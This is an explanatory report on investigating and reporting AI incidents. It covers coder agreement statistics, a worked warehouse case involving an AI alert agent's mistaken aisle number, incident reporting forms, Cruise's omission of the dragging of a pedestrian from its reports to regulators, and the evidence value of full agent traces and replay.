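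Allmendinger and colleagues report a real example of this effect. Two language models judged whether passages from companies' filings described the harm in 94 incidents. The models agreed 88% of the time when choosing between a specific match, a general match and a mismatch, and 98% of the time once the researchers merged the two kinds of match. Kappa was 0.79 both times, because almost every passage was a match and chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement on the merged categories.

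Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with more than two coders or with missing labels. In the example with 100 incidents, alpha is 0.378. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80.

### How often coders of AI incidents agree

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. They included an incident only if AI was "materially involved". Two coders independently labelled a random sample of 150 incidents before discussing their answers. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. Agreement measured by kappa was only 0.58 for a flag marking incidents whose harm could not be confirmed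 from the reports.

Because of these figures, Jiao and colleagues treat all their results about failure modes as provisional. The coders had particular trouble separating systems that violated the norms of their setting from systems that broke rules or regulations. Those two categories cover 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so another pair of coders might well have ranked the causes differently.

Allmendinger and colleagues had one language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, label all 9,001 incidents and a smaller one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, label a tenth of them. Over three runs, agreement between the models (kappa) was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.73 to 0.80 for where the harm arose. It was 0.86 to 0.92 for the system's provider but 0.66 to 0.84 for its deployer, perhaps because news reports often name the maker of a product but not the organisation using it. On 100 incidents, kappa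 between Opus 5.5 and a human coder was 0.92.

These figures do not measure agreement on whether AI contributed, because the models were labelling records already accepted as AI incidents. At an earlier stage, a language model assessed that question for OECD records with no match in the other two databases. It read each record's summary and kept the record only if harm had occurred and an AI system's development, use or malfunction was "part of how the harm came about". Ordinary malware and general IT failures did not count unless, according to the summary, AI was part of how they worked. The bear-repellent accident skipped this stage because it was already in the AI Incident Database.

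*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD monitor had more than 16,600 entries in July 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with 6,129 incidents from it. The difference between these totals doesn't show how often the model found that AI had played no part, because the researchers also merged entries about the same event and moved some into matching records from the other databases.

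The highest agreement among human coders comes from people with internal records. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious failures of a Microsoft service that runs AI models in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*. Five engineers sorted the failures into four categories, using logs, dashboards and teams' post-incident reports. The researchers then relabelled 31 independently and got a kappa of 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

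They report raw agreement of about 90%, but with this mix of categories, a kappa of 0.89 fits 29 matches out of 31 (94%) better than 28 (90%). One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.83.

| Study | Coders | Evidence | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers, 150 incidents | Public reports | Harm category; failure mode; unconfirmed harm | Alpha 0.73; alpha 0.67; kappa 0.58 |
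| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models, a tenth of 9,001 incidents | Database records and linked articles | Risk type, who was harmed, where the harm arose, provider, deployer | Kappa 0.66–0.92 |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | Engineers, 31 incidents | Internal logs and reports | Four categories of technical cause | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | Three researchers, five incidents | Existing database entries | Open-ended tags for security incidents | Average overlap 0.71 |

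The figure in the last row is a Jaccard index, the number of tags that all the coders share divided by the number that any of them used. It does not correct for chance agreement. The coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of the three had much less background than the third. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was only about 0.55. Comparing this figure with the 0.92 for Opus 5.5 would not measure how much language models have improved, because the two studies measured different tasks in different ways.

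### Why the figures are hard to compare

Engineers working from logs may agree more than researchers working from newspapers, but the table doesn't establish this, because the engineers had an easier task. They had only four categories, all 156 failures were of the same service, and they had practised on a pilot sample and rewritten their rules before they started. They also had completed investigations, while a provider in the first hours has only begun to investigate.

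The rules for incidents with several causes differ too. Jiao and colleagues' coders chose the cause closest to the harm, while Ranganathan and colleagues' engineers chose the one mentioned earliest in the incident summary. For the warehouse accident, the first rule would probably select the forklift's failure to stop. The result of the second rule would depend on who wrote the summary, since an engineer at the provider might begin with the broken sensor and a warehouse manager with the closed alert.

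A rule that selects the cause a document mentions first can raise agreement without making assessors better at finding causes. Two people can easily agree on which cause comes first, but they are relying on the document's author for the causal judgement.

Researchers describe similar agreement scores differently. Allmendinger and colleagues, following a scale from 1977, call scores from 0.66 upwards "substantial to almost perfect", while Jiao and colleagues call 0.67 "only moderate". A company that reads "substantial agreement" in a report should ask for the score, the question the coders answered and the evidence they had.

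None of the four studies measured how often two people with partial evidence agree that an AI system contributed to a harm. The nearest comparison may be drug-safety assessors, whose agreement also varied widely between studies.

### Agreeing and being wrong

On the morning of the bear-repellent accident, two careful assessors who read the town's first statement would both have recorded that a can fell off a shelf and that no AI system was involved. If the later account is right, a machine punctured the can, and both would have had the cause wrong. By the evening, they would have agreed that a robot did it, but they still would not have known whether the robot used AI.

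Agreement is good evidence only if the assessors could have made different mistakes. Suppose AI contributed to the harm in half of a set of cases, and each of two assessors is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree in 68%. Kappa is only 0.36, but when they agree, they are right 94% of the time.

If both assessors instead repeat a news report that is right 80% of the time, they always agree and kappa is 1, but their shared answer is still wrong 20% of the time. When the pair with the lower kappa agrees, its answer is more likely to be right.

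Language models can share mistakes for more reasons than people do. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 come from the same developer, and in Allmendinger and colleagues' study they read the same records under the same instructions, which were to use nothing else and to count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. Those instructions are sensible for a database, but under them two models can agree that a chatbot caused a death when the only evidence is the plaintiff's claim. Comparing the models with a human coder guards against some misreadings, but not against mistakes in the records.

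Internal records reduce this problem because they are closer to the event, but the problem remains if both assessors read the same summary or if a clock was wrong when the logs were made.

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement. If two assessors answer the same question differently, at least one of them is wrong or the question is unclear, and the company can usually find out which.

### A check that fits in an hour

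A company with a deadline can have two people judge the accident separately, though it can't calculate a kappa from one accident. A third person, the coordinator, prepares the evidence and does not vote.

| Minutes | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Coordinator | Writes one question that names the action and the causal test; gathers the original records and lists what is missing |
| 10–30 | Two assessors, separately | Answer yes, no or "cannot tell"; give a probability; quote the evidence; name the fact most likely to change the answer |
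| 30–45 | All three | Compare answers and look for the source of any disagreement; check one disputed fact if there is time |
| 45–60 | Coordinator | Saves both original answers, any changes and the reasons for them, then applies the reporting rule |

The assessors should not see the draft finding, because they would then judge whether it sounds reasonable instead of reaching their own finding. At least one should come from outside the team that built or ran the system, and preferably from another company, since that person may have different evidence and a different stake in the answer.

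The two coders should write their answers before they talk, or the less senior one may simply adopt the other's opinion. They can also follow a rule that Allmendinger and colleagues gave their models, that a label counts only if it is supported by words copied exactly from the record. A coordinator can check a quotation in seconds, which catches invented or misremembered evidence but not mistakes in the record itself.

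A language model can serve as an additional reader. It should get the same packet as the two assessors and give its answer before it sees what they wrote. It should not replace either of them, because nobody has shown that models judge causes reliably from the incomplete records of the first hours.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. If the assessors believe different facts, somebody should look for the missing record. If they understood the question differently, the coordinator should rewrite it and have both answer again. If they accept the same facts and the same test but weigh the evidence differently, the coordinator should keep both answers, because more discussion may only produce a compromise that neither believes.

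To decide whether to report, the company can use the earlier threshold of about 9%. It should report if either assessor's estimate is above the threshold. Averaging the estimates or taking a majority vote with a third assessor would hide the disagreement. If both estimates are below the threshold and no law requires a report, the company can wait, but it should set a time to look again.

Suppose an assessor working alone would miss 20% of genuine contributions and raise a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If two assessors' mistakes are independent, both would miss only 4% of genuine contributions, but at least one would raise a false alarm in 19% of the other cases. Among 100 cases of each kind, reporting whenever either assessor finds a contribution would prevent 16 missed reports and add 9 needless ones, compared with using one assessor. This is worthwhile when missed reports are much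 worse than needless ones. The benefit shrinks if both assessors rely on the same mistaken record.

Allmendinger and colleagues used similar reasoning to set a default for grouping database records. When it was unclear whether two records described the same incident, the model kept them separate, since a false match would erase an incident and a missed match would only leave a duplicate.

None of the studies tested a check like this one under a deadline, but a company can try it on old near misses to see which questions cause trouble. The resulting kappa would be too imprecise to be of much use at first. With 20 cases split evenly between "yes" and "no" and 80% agreement, its confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.95.

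### Two assessors in the warehouse

On the second morning, the provider of the scheduling agent asks an engineer from another of its products and the warehouse company's safety officer to act as assessors. The coordinator asks them, "Would the worker have avoided injury if the alert agent had left the aisle 14 alert open and everything else that night had begun the same?"

The engineer answers yes, gives a probability of 85%, and cites the mismatched aisle numbers and the night desk's statement that open alerts reroute vehicles.

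The safety officer answers no and gives a probability of 40%. The officer accepts that the agent misread the number, but points out that the night desk was describing the standard product. Nobody has checked this warehouse's settings.

The provider should report under either estimate, since both are far above 9%. The disagreement still affects what goes in the report, and it is about a fact that can be tested. The engineer runs the routing program with the warehouse's own settings and the alert left open, and the program sends the forklift down another aisle. The safety officer raises the estimate to 80% but no higher, because a forklift with a broken sensor might have hit the worker elsewhere.

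They also disagree about the supervisor. Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook has one label for decisions that a person approves before they take effect and another for actions that nobody reviews. The engineer picks the first because the supervisor approved the schedule, while the safety officer picks the second because nobody approved closing the alert. Each is right about a different action, so the finding needs a separate sentence for each action.

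The coordinator then looks for evidence that both assessors accepted without checking, and finds that they used the same timeline, which one of the provider's engineers had assembled from several systems. If the systems' clocks differed, both assessors may have the order of events wrong. The forklift's own log uses a single clock, so it can show the correct order if it lists both the arrival of the new schedule and the emergency stop. The safety officer finds both entries, with the schedule first.

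The coordinator adds a line to the finding: "Two assessors put the chance that the closed alert was necessary for the injury at 85% and 80%. The second assessor's estimate was 40% until we tested the routing program with this warehouse's settings."

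## Writing a first report that can be corrected

The warehouse finding now contains two estimates and the reason one of them changed. Few official forms have an obvious place for that. They also differ in how much a reporter must write about the cause at the start and whether they accept "unknown" as an answer.

### Questions about cause on five forms

The European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has one open text box for what went wrong, the effects and the "likely causality". In a first report, the provider also gives its preliminary conclusions, the investigations it still plans and the expected date of its next report. The provider describes root causes only in the final report. One type of final report is for incidents that turn out not to be reportable, so a provider that reported too early can close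 the case normally.

Developers of general-purpose models use a different template. According to act legal, their first report covers the chain of events and the available evidence of the model's involvement, and the root-cause analysis can come later. They also note any information they don't have. The template has no clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

For the OECD, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, propose a form with 29 items, of which seven are mandatory. One mandatory item is how the AI system relates to the incident. Reporters can tick several answers:

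- Direct cause: the system was the primary reason, because of a malfunction or a wrong output.
- Contributing factor: the system played a supportive or secondary role.
- Failure to act: the system did not detect or respond to something it was expected to handle.
- Overreliance and intentional misuse: a user depended on the system too much or misused it.
- Human error: a developer, operator or user made a mistake.
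- Failure to comply with legal frameworks: the system worked as intended but broke the law.

The categories include "other" but not "unknown". They also overlap. The example of overreliance is a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggested by an AI tool. Another reporter could tick "direct cause" for the same case because the tool's output was wrong.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the four items New York's form will have: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. None is specifically about the cause. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, but the section does not require one.

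Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the reporter first describes what the system observably did and is told to avoid causal explanations. A separate part covers suspected contributing factors, with space for a written description and tick boxes, including one for "unknown". The reporter marks dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown, but there are no such labels for causes. Someone who ticks "model issue" can therefore show only in the written description whether this is a guess or close to certain.

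The table shows what the warehouse agent's provider might enter one day after the accident, ignoring which forms would legally apply.

| Form | Entry about the cause | Can the provider answer "unknown"? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, high-risk systems | A paragraph in its own words | Yes, by listing planned investigations |
| Commission, general-purpose models | The chain of events and the evidence | Yes, by recording what is missing |
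| OECD | "Contributing factor" and "failure to act", perhaps also "overreliance" and "human error" | Only under "other" |
| New York | Nothing beyond the short statement and the reasons | No need to |
| Sidhu and colleagues | "Model issue" and "deployment context", perhaps also "user behaviour" | Yes |

### Open questions or fixed categories

On the OECD's form, the provider could reasonably tick four of the six boxes. An official would then know that several things went wrong, but not that the injury probably would not have happened without the closed alert. Early ticks are also guesses, and once an authority counts them in its statistics, they look the same as the results of finished investigations. These are good reasons to let reporters describe the cause in their own words at first.

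But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without enough guidance may produce uninformative reports. A provider can fill the Commission's text box with only "The cause is under investigation." Tick boxes remind people of causes they had not considered, and Perset and colleagues add that predefined answers make reports easier to compare. Ease of comparison is now a weaker reason to use tick boxes, because language models can sort written descriptions into categories, in some studies about as consistently as people do.

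A first report works best with fixed questions about things the reporter can observe, such as which software version was running, and an open question about the cause. A list of possible causes can accompany the open question as a reminder, if it includes "unknown".

### Facts, inferences and unknowns

Suppose the provider writes, "The alert agent misread the aisle number and caused the accident." This sentence combines claims that need different evidence. The log shows only that the aisle numbers don't match. The provider is inferring that the model misread the number, but the code connecting the model to the alert queue might have swapped the digits. The provider is also inferring that the worker would otherwise have escaped injury, and that depends on the routing program. If the provider writes these claims as separate sentences, it can later correct one without withdrawing the others.

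An observed fact needs a source, such as a log or a witness. A causal inference needs a reason and a level of confidence, with a rough number next to any word such as "likely", because people interpret these words differently. In reports by the UN's climate panel, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while in US intelligence reports it means 55% to 80%. The Commission's template uses the word without defining it. In the 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" in an estimate they had written together, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

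For each important unknown, the report should name the record or test that could settle it and give a date. The causal paragraph of the provider's first report, sent late on the morning of 2 December, about a day after the accident, could read:

> At 02:10 on 1 December, our alert agent closed an alert about aisle 14 with a command that named aisle 41. The night supervisor approved the new schedule, and forty seconds later a forklift injured a worker in aisle 14. The forklift's proximity sensor had been faulty for a day. We think the worker would probably have avoided injury if the alert had stayed open (80–85%), because the routing program would then have sent the forklift down another aisle. We also think a working sensor would have prevented the injury (about 90%), but nobody has tested this. We do not know why the agent named the wrong aisle, or whether the approval screen showed the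 obstruction. The warehouse will send us a copy of the screen by 4 December and the results of a braking test by 9 December. We will report again by 11 December.

Suppose the braking test then gives a surprising result. On day 10, the provider writes:

> We have changed one finding. On 2 December, we put the chance that a working sensor would have prevented the injury at about 90%, and we now put it at about 15%. In the braking test, an identical forklift with a working sensor needed almost 3 metres to stop, but camera footage shows the worker stepping out from behind the obstruction 1 to 2 metres ahead of the forklift. The fault may still have made the injury worse, because a working sensor would have slowed the forklift. Our estimate for the closed alert is still 80–85%. The approval screen listed only vehicles and routes, and ten supervisors at other sites saw the same schedule on the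 same screen without rejecting it. We therefore put the chance that a careful reading would have prevented the accident at 25% at most. We still do not know why the agent named the wrong aisle. We will replay that decision and report the result by 18 December.

The update starts with what changed and repeats the old figure, so an official can find the correction without comparing two documents. The correction is also unwelcome to the provider, which can no longer say the sensor would have prevented the injury, and this is the kind of correction a company will be most tempted to delay.

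The 90% was too high for an untested claim. But the provider had admitted that nobody had tested it, so readers are unlikely to take the correction as a sign that the provider had lied.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors, knew the most important fact about a crash within hours but left it out of its first written report. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents to reconstruct what happened, and Cruise filed the firm's findings with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

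At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crosswalk against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to a Cruise statement quoted by TipRanks, the robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The robotaxi then tried to pull over without having detected that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The police concluded that the Nissan's driver was "most at fault".

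| Time | What people at Cruise knew | What Cruise told others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, within minutes | A 14-second video shows the Nissan hitting the pedestrian but not the dragging | |
| 3 October, 12:16 a.m. | The communications staff don't know that the car moved again | They draft a statement that it "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact |
| 3:45 a.m. | The director of systems integrity tells an internal channel with 77 members that the car moved, apparently with the pedestrian under it | |
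| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging | They leave the public statement as it is, and staff repeat the "complete stop" line to reporters into the afternoon |
| 10:30 a.m. | Notes from a preparatory meeting call the movement the "biggest issue candidly" | Staff brief NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging; the video fails to play properly |
| Afternoon | More than 100 employees have been told | The written one-day report omits the dragging; Cruise sends NHTSA the full video the same day |
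| 10 days after the crash | | The next written report does not correct the omission |
| 13 October | A company lawyer objects to the "complete stop" line | Cruise stops using it |

The "complete stop" line began as an honest mistake. Staff inferred what the car did after the collision and wrote it as though they had seen it. They could have written "Our video does not show what the car did after the impact," which would have been true at 12:16 a.m. and easy to update a few hours later. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

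By the time Cruise decided not to correct the line, its leaders knew about the dragging. One person recalled the reasoning as "we would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Early news stories had wrongly blamed the robotaxi for the first collision, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing, correctly, that the Nissan had caused it, but this did not explain what their own car did afterwards.

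Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and answer their questions. Before the briefing, NHTSA had asked how the car behaved after the impact and whether its software could tell that a pedestrian was trapped. When the connection failed, nobody from Cruise volunteered the answer. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise staff said they had played the full video for the department, but Quinn Emanuel could not determine which video the department's officials saw. A written sentence stating that the car had dragged the pedestrian would have avoided that dispute.

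Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not show an intention to mislead regulators, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Because Cruise sent the video the same day, it is less plausible that the company planned to hide the dragging permanently. But sending the video did not correct the written report, which had to include "post-crash details".

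The open question on NHTSA's form did not prevent the omission. A fixed question such as "Did the vehicle move after the first contact?" might have worked better, because someone at Cruise would have had to tick "yes", "no" or "unknown", and by that afternoon "yes" was the only honest answer.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company then took its cars off US streets, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports (The Verge Today, 2024). To settle the criminal charge, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

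### Admissions and omissions

Companies have reason to fear what they write in a first report, because in US federal courts an opponent can generally use a company's own statements against it. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that their claim is more likely true than not, so the injured worker's lawyer would want to quote the "80–85%" in the provider's report.

Some laws and forms offer protection, but most of it is weaker than it sounds.

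| Law or form | Protection for the report | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft template, high-risk systems | Submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed, or that it "caused or contributed to" the incident | Does not stop a claimant from using the report in court |
| Commission's template, general-purpose models | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing | The same |
| New York's RAISE Act | Exempt from public-records requests, even after the state passes the report to another agency | The attorney general may receive it, and nothing in the reporting section keeps it out of court |
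| California's SB 53 | Exempt from public-records requests | Does not by itself keep the report out of court |
| US medical-device rules, manufacturers | A report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the harm | A claimant may still try to use it |
| US medical-device law, hospitals | Private parties cannot use the report in a civil case, unless the hospital knew it was false | Does not cover manufacturers |

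The hospital rule gives the strongest protection in the table, but a hospital loses that protection if it knowingly reports something false. Legislators could take the same approach to AI incidents and protect at least a company's statement of how confident it is in a cause. Companies would then have less reason to leave that statement out.

Without such a rule, a company has to weigh the risk of admitting something against the penalty for leaving it out. In New York, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *NY RAISE Act Critical Safety Incident Reporting*. A jury ordered Tesla to pay far more, $242.6 million, over the Autopilot crash in Florida. A company that cared only about money might stay silent if fines were the only cost and the omission was unlikely to be discovered.

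Cruise's fines totaled only $2 million, but it also lost its permit and much of its credibility. The case shows how hard it is to keep a fact secret once a hundred employees know it and a camera has recorded it. We can't infer from it how often regulators punish omissions, because nobody hears about the ones they never discover.

Facts and opinions about the cause also carry different legal risks. A claimant could have proved the dragging from the video, so admitting it would have added little to Cruise's legal exposure, but an estimate such as "80–85%" gives a claimant something new. The provider should therefore report known facts fully, even if its lawyers are nervous. It can limit the risk from its estimates by giving the evidence behind them and leaving out words such as "fault" and "negligent", which it does not need to describe a cause. If the form includes a question about the likely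 cause, omitting the estimate could make the report misleading.

### Judging first reports afterwards

A company can check its first reports once the investigations are finished. The simplest measure is the share of causal findings that the company later reversed. In the warehouse case, that share is one of two so far, since the company reversed the finding about the sensor but not the one about the closed alert.

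A low share of reversed findings is not always good. If a company gives its findings 80% confidence on average, about a fifth of them should turn out to be wrong. If it never reverses any, its confidence estimates may be too cautious, or it may have stopped looking for evidence against its findings. The Commission's template would also let an authority count how many first reports end as "non-reportable", but that count would not include cases where the company was right that an incident was reportable but wrong about its cause.

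The time to the first correction should be measured from when someone in the company had the new evidence, not from the date of the first report. If a company counted only from the first report, it could make its delay look shorter by filing late. The warehouse's provider had the braking results on 9 December and corrected its finding two days later. At Cruise, the director of systems integrity reported the movement at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, before the company had filed anything, but the written account was still wrong ten days after the crash.

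Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. About 80% of the findings that a company reports with 80% confidence should turn out to be right. If only 12 of 20 such findings are right, the company is probably overconfident, because 12 or fewer would be right only about 3% of the time if each finding independently had an 80% chance of being right.

Calibration alone can reward vagueness. If half of all suspected causes are confirmed, a company that always writes "50%" is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, also rewards confident answers that turn out to be right. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of finding $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the final investigation confirms it and 0 if not, the score over $n$ findings is

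$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the final investigation confirms the closed alert, which the more cautious assessor put at 80%, and rejects the sensor, which the provider put at 90%, the warehouse report's score is $(0.04 + 0.81)/2 = 0.425$. The provider would have done better by writing "50%" both times, but two findings are far too few to judge the provider by.

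All these measures depend on the final investigation being right, and the company that wrote the first report usually carries it out. A team that never admits a mistake will have no reversals and an excellent Brier score. Someone outside the team should therefore decide which findings the evidence confirmed, and should count the unresolved ones separately. Authorities could use the same measures to compare companies, but none of the five forms has a field for numerical confidence.

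## Recording and preserving the evidence a fast decision needs

The warehouse provider could not explain in its second report why the alert agent named aisle 41 in a command about aisle 14. The exact text the model received would show whether the model misread the number or the code around it swapped the digits, but only if somebody saved the text that night.

### How much full records help

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much records of this kind help. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three agent systems. Of these failures, 91 come from Magentic-One, 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. SWE-Agent has no separate agents to blame, so each of its failures is labelled with one of its functions, such as planning or using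 tools.

To collect the traces, the researchers placed a small program between the agents and the model. It forwards every request and saves it with the response, so the agents need no changes. Each step in the benchmark therefore has its complete input and output, along with any replies from tools. Each trace also has metadata: the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

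The logs in Who&When, the older benchmark, mostly contain what the agents wrote and little of what they read. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the benchmark's 184 failures, a developer could not reliably find the cause from these logs.

Three experienced developers labelled the TraceElephant failures. Before they discussed the labels, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The figure for the step is just below 0.67, the conventional minimum for even tentative conclusions. The precision of both figures is unclear, because the study says the developers split the failures evenly but doesn't give the number that more than one of them labelled independently. They later agreed on every label.

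The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and step, and varied what it could see.

| What GPT-4o could use | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Everything, and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first four rows use the same failures, labels and model, so they are good evidence that missing records cause many wrong attributions. The study reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy, which is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. This means GPT-4o found the right step in about 29 more of the 220 failures.

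Inputs and metadata help much more together than separately. Adding metadata to the outputs raises step accuracy by 2 percentage points and adding inputs raises it by 6, but adding both raises it by 13. This makes sense because TraceElephant attributes a failure to an agent that was supposed to catch another's mistake and didn't. Someone who reads everything that agent read, but doesn't know its job was to check, may still blame the wrong agent.

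Even with everything available, GPT-4o named the wrong step in about seven out of ten failures. It did worst when an early mistake took a long time to show. On Magentic-One's failures, it found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a trace but only 8% of those in the first third. The researchers also gave it the correct answer to each task or the results of software tests, which an accident investigator may not have. Without this help, step accuracy was 26% from the full trace and 28% with replay.

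Newer models may gain more or less from full records. Opus 5 found the right step in 36% of the Magentic-One traces from Who&When. That is better than GPT-4o did with complete inputs, although the two benchmarks define the decisive step differently. The TraceElephant failures were also all wrong answers or faulty code, so they can't show which records would reveal that a supervisor or a broken sensor contributed to an injury.

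### Which records answer which questions

The framework by Ezell and colleagues covers system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, which helps investigators decide what else to record. It is adapted from aviation methods that trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's slip. It divides cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, without implying that an agent thinks like a person.

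In the warehouse, the checker's tool returned the message "aisle 14: obstruction", but the checker passed the schedule anyway. This looks like a failure of observation if the obstruction never appears in the checker's written reasoning, and a failure of understanding if it appears there as already cleared. But the scaffolding may have cut the message off before the model received it, which would make the cause a system factor rather than a cognitive error. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the tool's reply, the model's exact input and its written reasoning.

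| Record | Question it answers | Cause it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each step | Did the model receive the right facts and instructions? | System or contextual |
| Output of each step, with any written reasoning | What did the agent decide, and what reason did it write beforehand? | Cognitive, with clues to the others |
| Tool calls, results and error messages | Did the tool return something wrong, or did the agent misread a correct result? | Contextual or cognitive |
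| Versions of the model, instructions and scaffolding | Did the behaviour begin with a recent change? | System |
| Sampling settings | How often does the same input lead to the same action? | Any, through replay |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | Would a narrower role have blocked the action? | Contextual |
| Identity of each agent and user | Which agent or person acted? | Any |
| Human approvals, with the screen and the time spent | Could a careful reader have stopped this? | A person's part |
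| Clock differences between systems | Did the suspected cause come before the harm? | Any |
| State of the surroundings, such as alerts, routes and vehicle positions | What would have happened otherwise? | Contextual |

Some of these records are easy to add. The three warehouse agents share one account, so the alert queue cannot show which of them closed the alert, but it could if each agent had its own account. Each system can also log once an hour how far its clock is from a common reference. The approval software can log when the supervisor opened the schedule and when they approved it, though a schedule can stay open for five minutes without anyone reading it.

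The state of an agent's environment is easy to overlook because it is part of other software. Ezell and colleagues recommend saving a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it. They give the example of a browser agent, whose screenshots may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session.

Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records, such as records of the risks a company assumed, the safeguards it chose and how problems should be escalated. In the warehouse case, these could show whether the provider had expected supervisors to approve schedules without reading them.

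### Replay and run-to-run variation

A provider that has the complete inputs to a decision can replay it. Chen and colleagues automated this with a model that proposed up to three suspect steps and predicted what each would have produced without the error. The system then ran again up to the suspect step, where the researchers' software changed the input to steer the agent away from the error. The model checked whether the next three steps matched its prediction.

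Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or two more correct answers for each of the three systems, which is too few to be confident that replay helps. The researchers did not run the tasks to the end, because a run with one error corrected may fail for another reason and random differences build up over a longer run. Their replays therefore tested whether an error disappeared locally. It is harder to establish whether the harm would also have disappeared, which the but-for test requires.

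Two runs can differ even when everything in the record is identical. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the random process, makes the same output more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the accident. When rerunning the system, the provider should feed in the tools' recorded replies, because live tools would return current data. It should also use an isolated environment, so that a command to close an alert can't close a real one.

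One replay therefore proves little, but many replays show how often the error recurs. Suppose the provider recovers the alert agent's exact input from the model developer's 30-day copy. The alert in that input correctly lists aisle 14, so the code did not swap the digits. The input also contains a list of alerts closed earlier that night, the latest for aisle 41. An engineer suspects that this list caused the error. The agent names aisle 41 in 30 of 50 replays with the list and in 5 of 50 without it.

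Let $p_1$ be the error rate with the list and $p_0$ the rate without it. The probability that removing the list would have prevented the error that night is at least

$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}=\frac{0.6-0.1}{0.6}\approx 0.83$$

Suppose 60 of 100 runs go wrong with the list, and only 10 of the same 100 would go wrong without it. The list must then have been necessary for at least 50 of the 60 errors, or about 83%. Based on 50 replays with the list and 50 without, the 95% confidence interval for this minimum share is about 60% to 93%. Both the estimate and the interval assume that the agent behaves in the test as it did on the night.

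The provider can use this result to estimate the chance that removing the list would have prevented the injury. It already puts the chance that an open alert would have saved the worker at 80–85%. If the agent had read the right number, found the aisle obstructed and left the alert open, the chance of preventing the injury is roughly 0.83 × 0.8, or two in three.

A single replay would have produced the correct aisle 40% of the time, so an engineer who stopped there might have cleared the model by mistake. Rare errors are even harder to reproduce. If an agent makes an error in 2% of runs, there is a 36% chance that it will not appear in 50 replays. The engineer would need about 150 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

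### Logging law and standards

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale and let deployers monitor the system's operation. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article lists minimum contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It has no such list for other systems, so a provider could argue that an entry such as "alert closed, 02:10" is enough, although an investigator could do little with it.

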